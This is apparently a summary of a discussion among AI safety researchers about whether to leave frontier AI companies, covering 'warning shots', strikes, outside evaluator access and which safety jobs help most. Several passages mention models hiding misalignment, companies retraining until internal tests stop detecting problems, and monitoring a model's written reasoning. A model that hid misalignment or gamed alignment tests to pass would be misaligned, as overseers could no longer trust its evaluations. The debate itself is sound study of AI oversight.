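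The post answers an argument for leaving based on "warning shots", accidents serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to survive. According to this argument, safety researchers who prevent such accidents also prevent the public reaction that could bring about a pause. One commenter compared preventing them to rescuing a serial killer from a cliff when he will probably kill ten more people.

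A member of OpenAI's alignment team replied that people who make things worse now in the hope of improving them later usually just make them worse. The objection is strong because nobody can control how much damage an accident does or how governments respond. The July attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some training and improve its security, but it has not led to a treaty. Someone who let a similar attack happen would cause definite harm for a very uncertain benefit. A second commenter distinguished causing an accident from declining to protect a reckless company from the consequences of its own behaviour. The distinction is reasonable when the company bears those consequences, but not when they fall on a victim like Hugging Face, which has done nothing reckless.

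Another participant gave a better argument for leaving, which is that much of the safety work at these companies hides misalignment instead of fixing it. In this view, the improvements from Microsoft's erratic early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, to the finished GPT-4 were superficial, and commercial progress would have stalled if alignment researchers had refused to make them. The participant pointed to Elon Musk's xAI, which has few such researchers and whose chatbot Grok has repeatedly embarrassed it.

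The reply was that the companies would have found less careful people to do the same work, and that Grok had few users for other reasons, since it was neither first nor best. Both answers seem right about routine fixes, which a company with customers will always pay somebody to make, but they are less persuasive about work that only a handful of people can do.

Another commenter suggested comparing Anthropic, which spends heavily on aligning its current models, with OpenAI, which in the commenter's view spends much less. Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks better, but the commenter saw nothing close to a tenfold difference overall. The companies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is a poor test of how much that spending matters. The alignment researcher at OpenAI disputed that safety staff there were powerless, but did not expect outsiders to believe this and hoped the company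 would show it by its actions.

Several participants thought the particular job mattered more than the employer. They considered these kinds of work more clearly beneficial:

- keeping secure records of what models do, preferably where an outside body can read them and the company can't delete them
- getting independent evaluators access to systems and staff
- keeping a model's written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it
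- studying what happens inside models, and deliberately training misaligned ones to learn how misalignment works

Even with records and outside access, a company may show evaluators only what it wants them to see, or keep retraining a model until an internal test no longer detects a problem. But records and outside access would also help a campaign for a pause by giving the public evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. An employee who can secure them may do more for a pause than another outside volunteer could.

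Employees also have bargaining power while companies still need them. One commenter expected that power to disappear within 3 to 24 months as AI took over employees' work. Another suggested that safety researchers should threaten to resign together or strike unless their company did much more to bring about something like Plan A. A joint threat would be more effective than separate resignations, since a company can replace one person quietly. The 1,224 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" showed that employees can organise across companies, although signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

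Researchers can leave an AI company and continue their research elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, where his work can inform people outside the company. This is a good compromise for researchers who need some access to frontier models but do not want to help sell them. It works less well for those who need to change how a company trains its next model.

One participant said a researcher should leave and tell the public if the job becomes producing good scores on alignment tests while ignoring clear signs of misalignment, or if the company covers up a serious incident. Employees who stay could write down conditions like these in advance and show them to someone outside the company. Otherwise they will have to decide whether things have become bad enough to leave when their colleagues, salary and years of work all give them reasons to stay.
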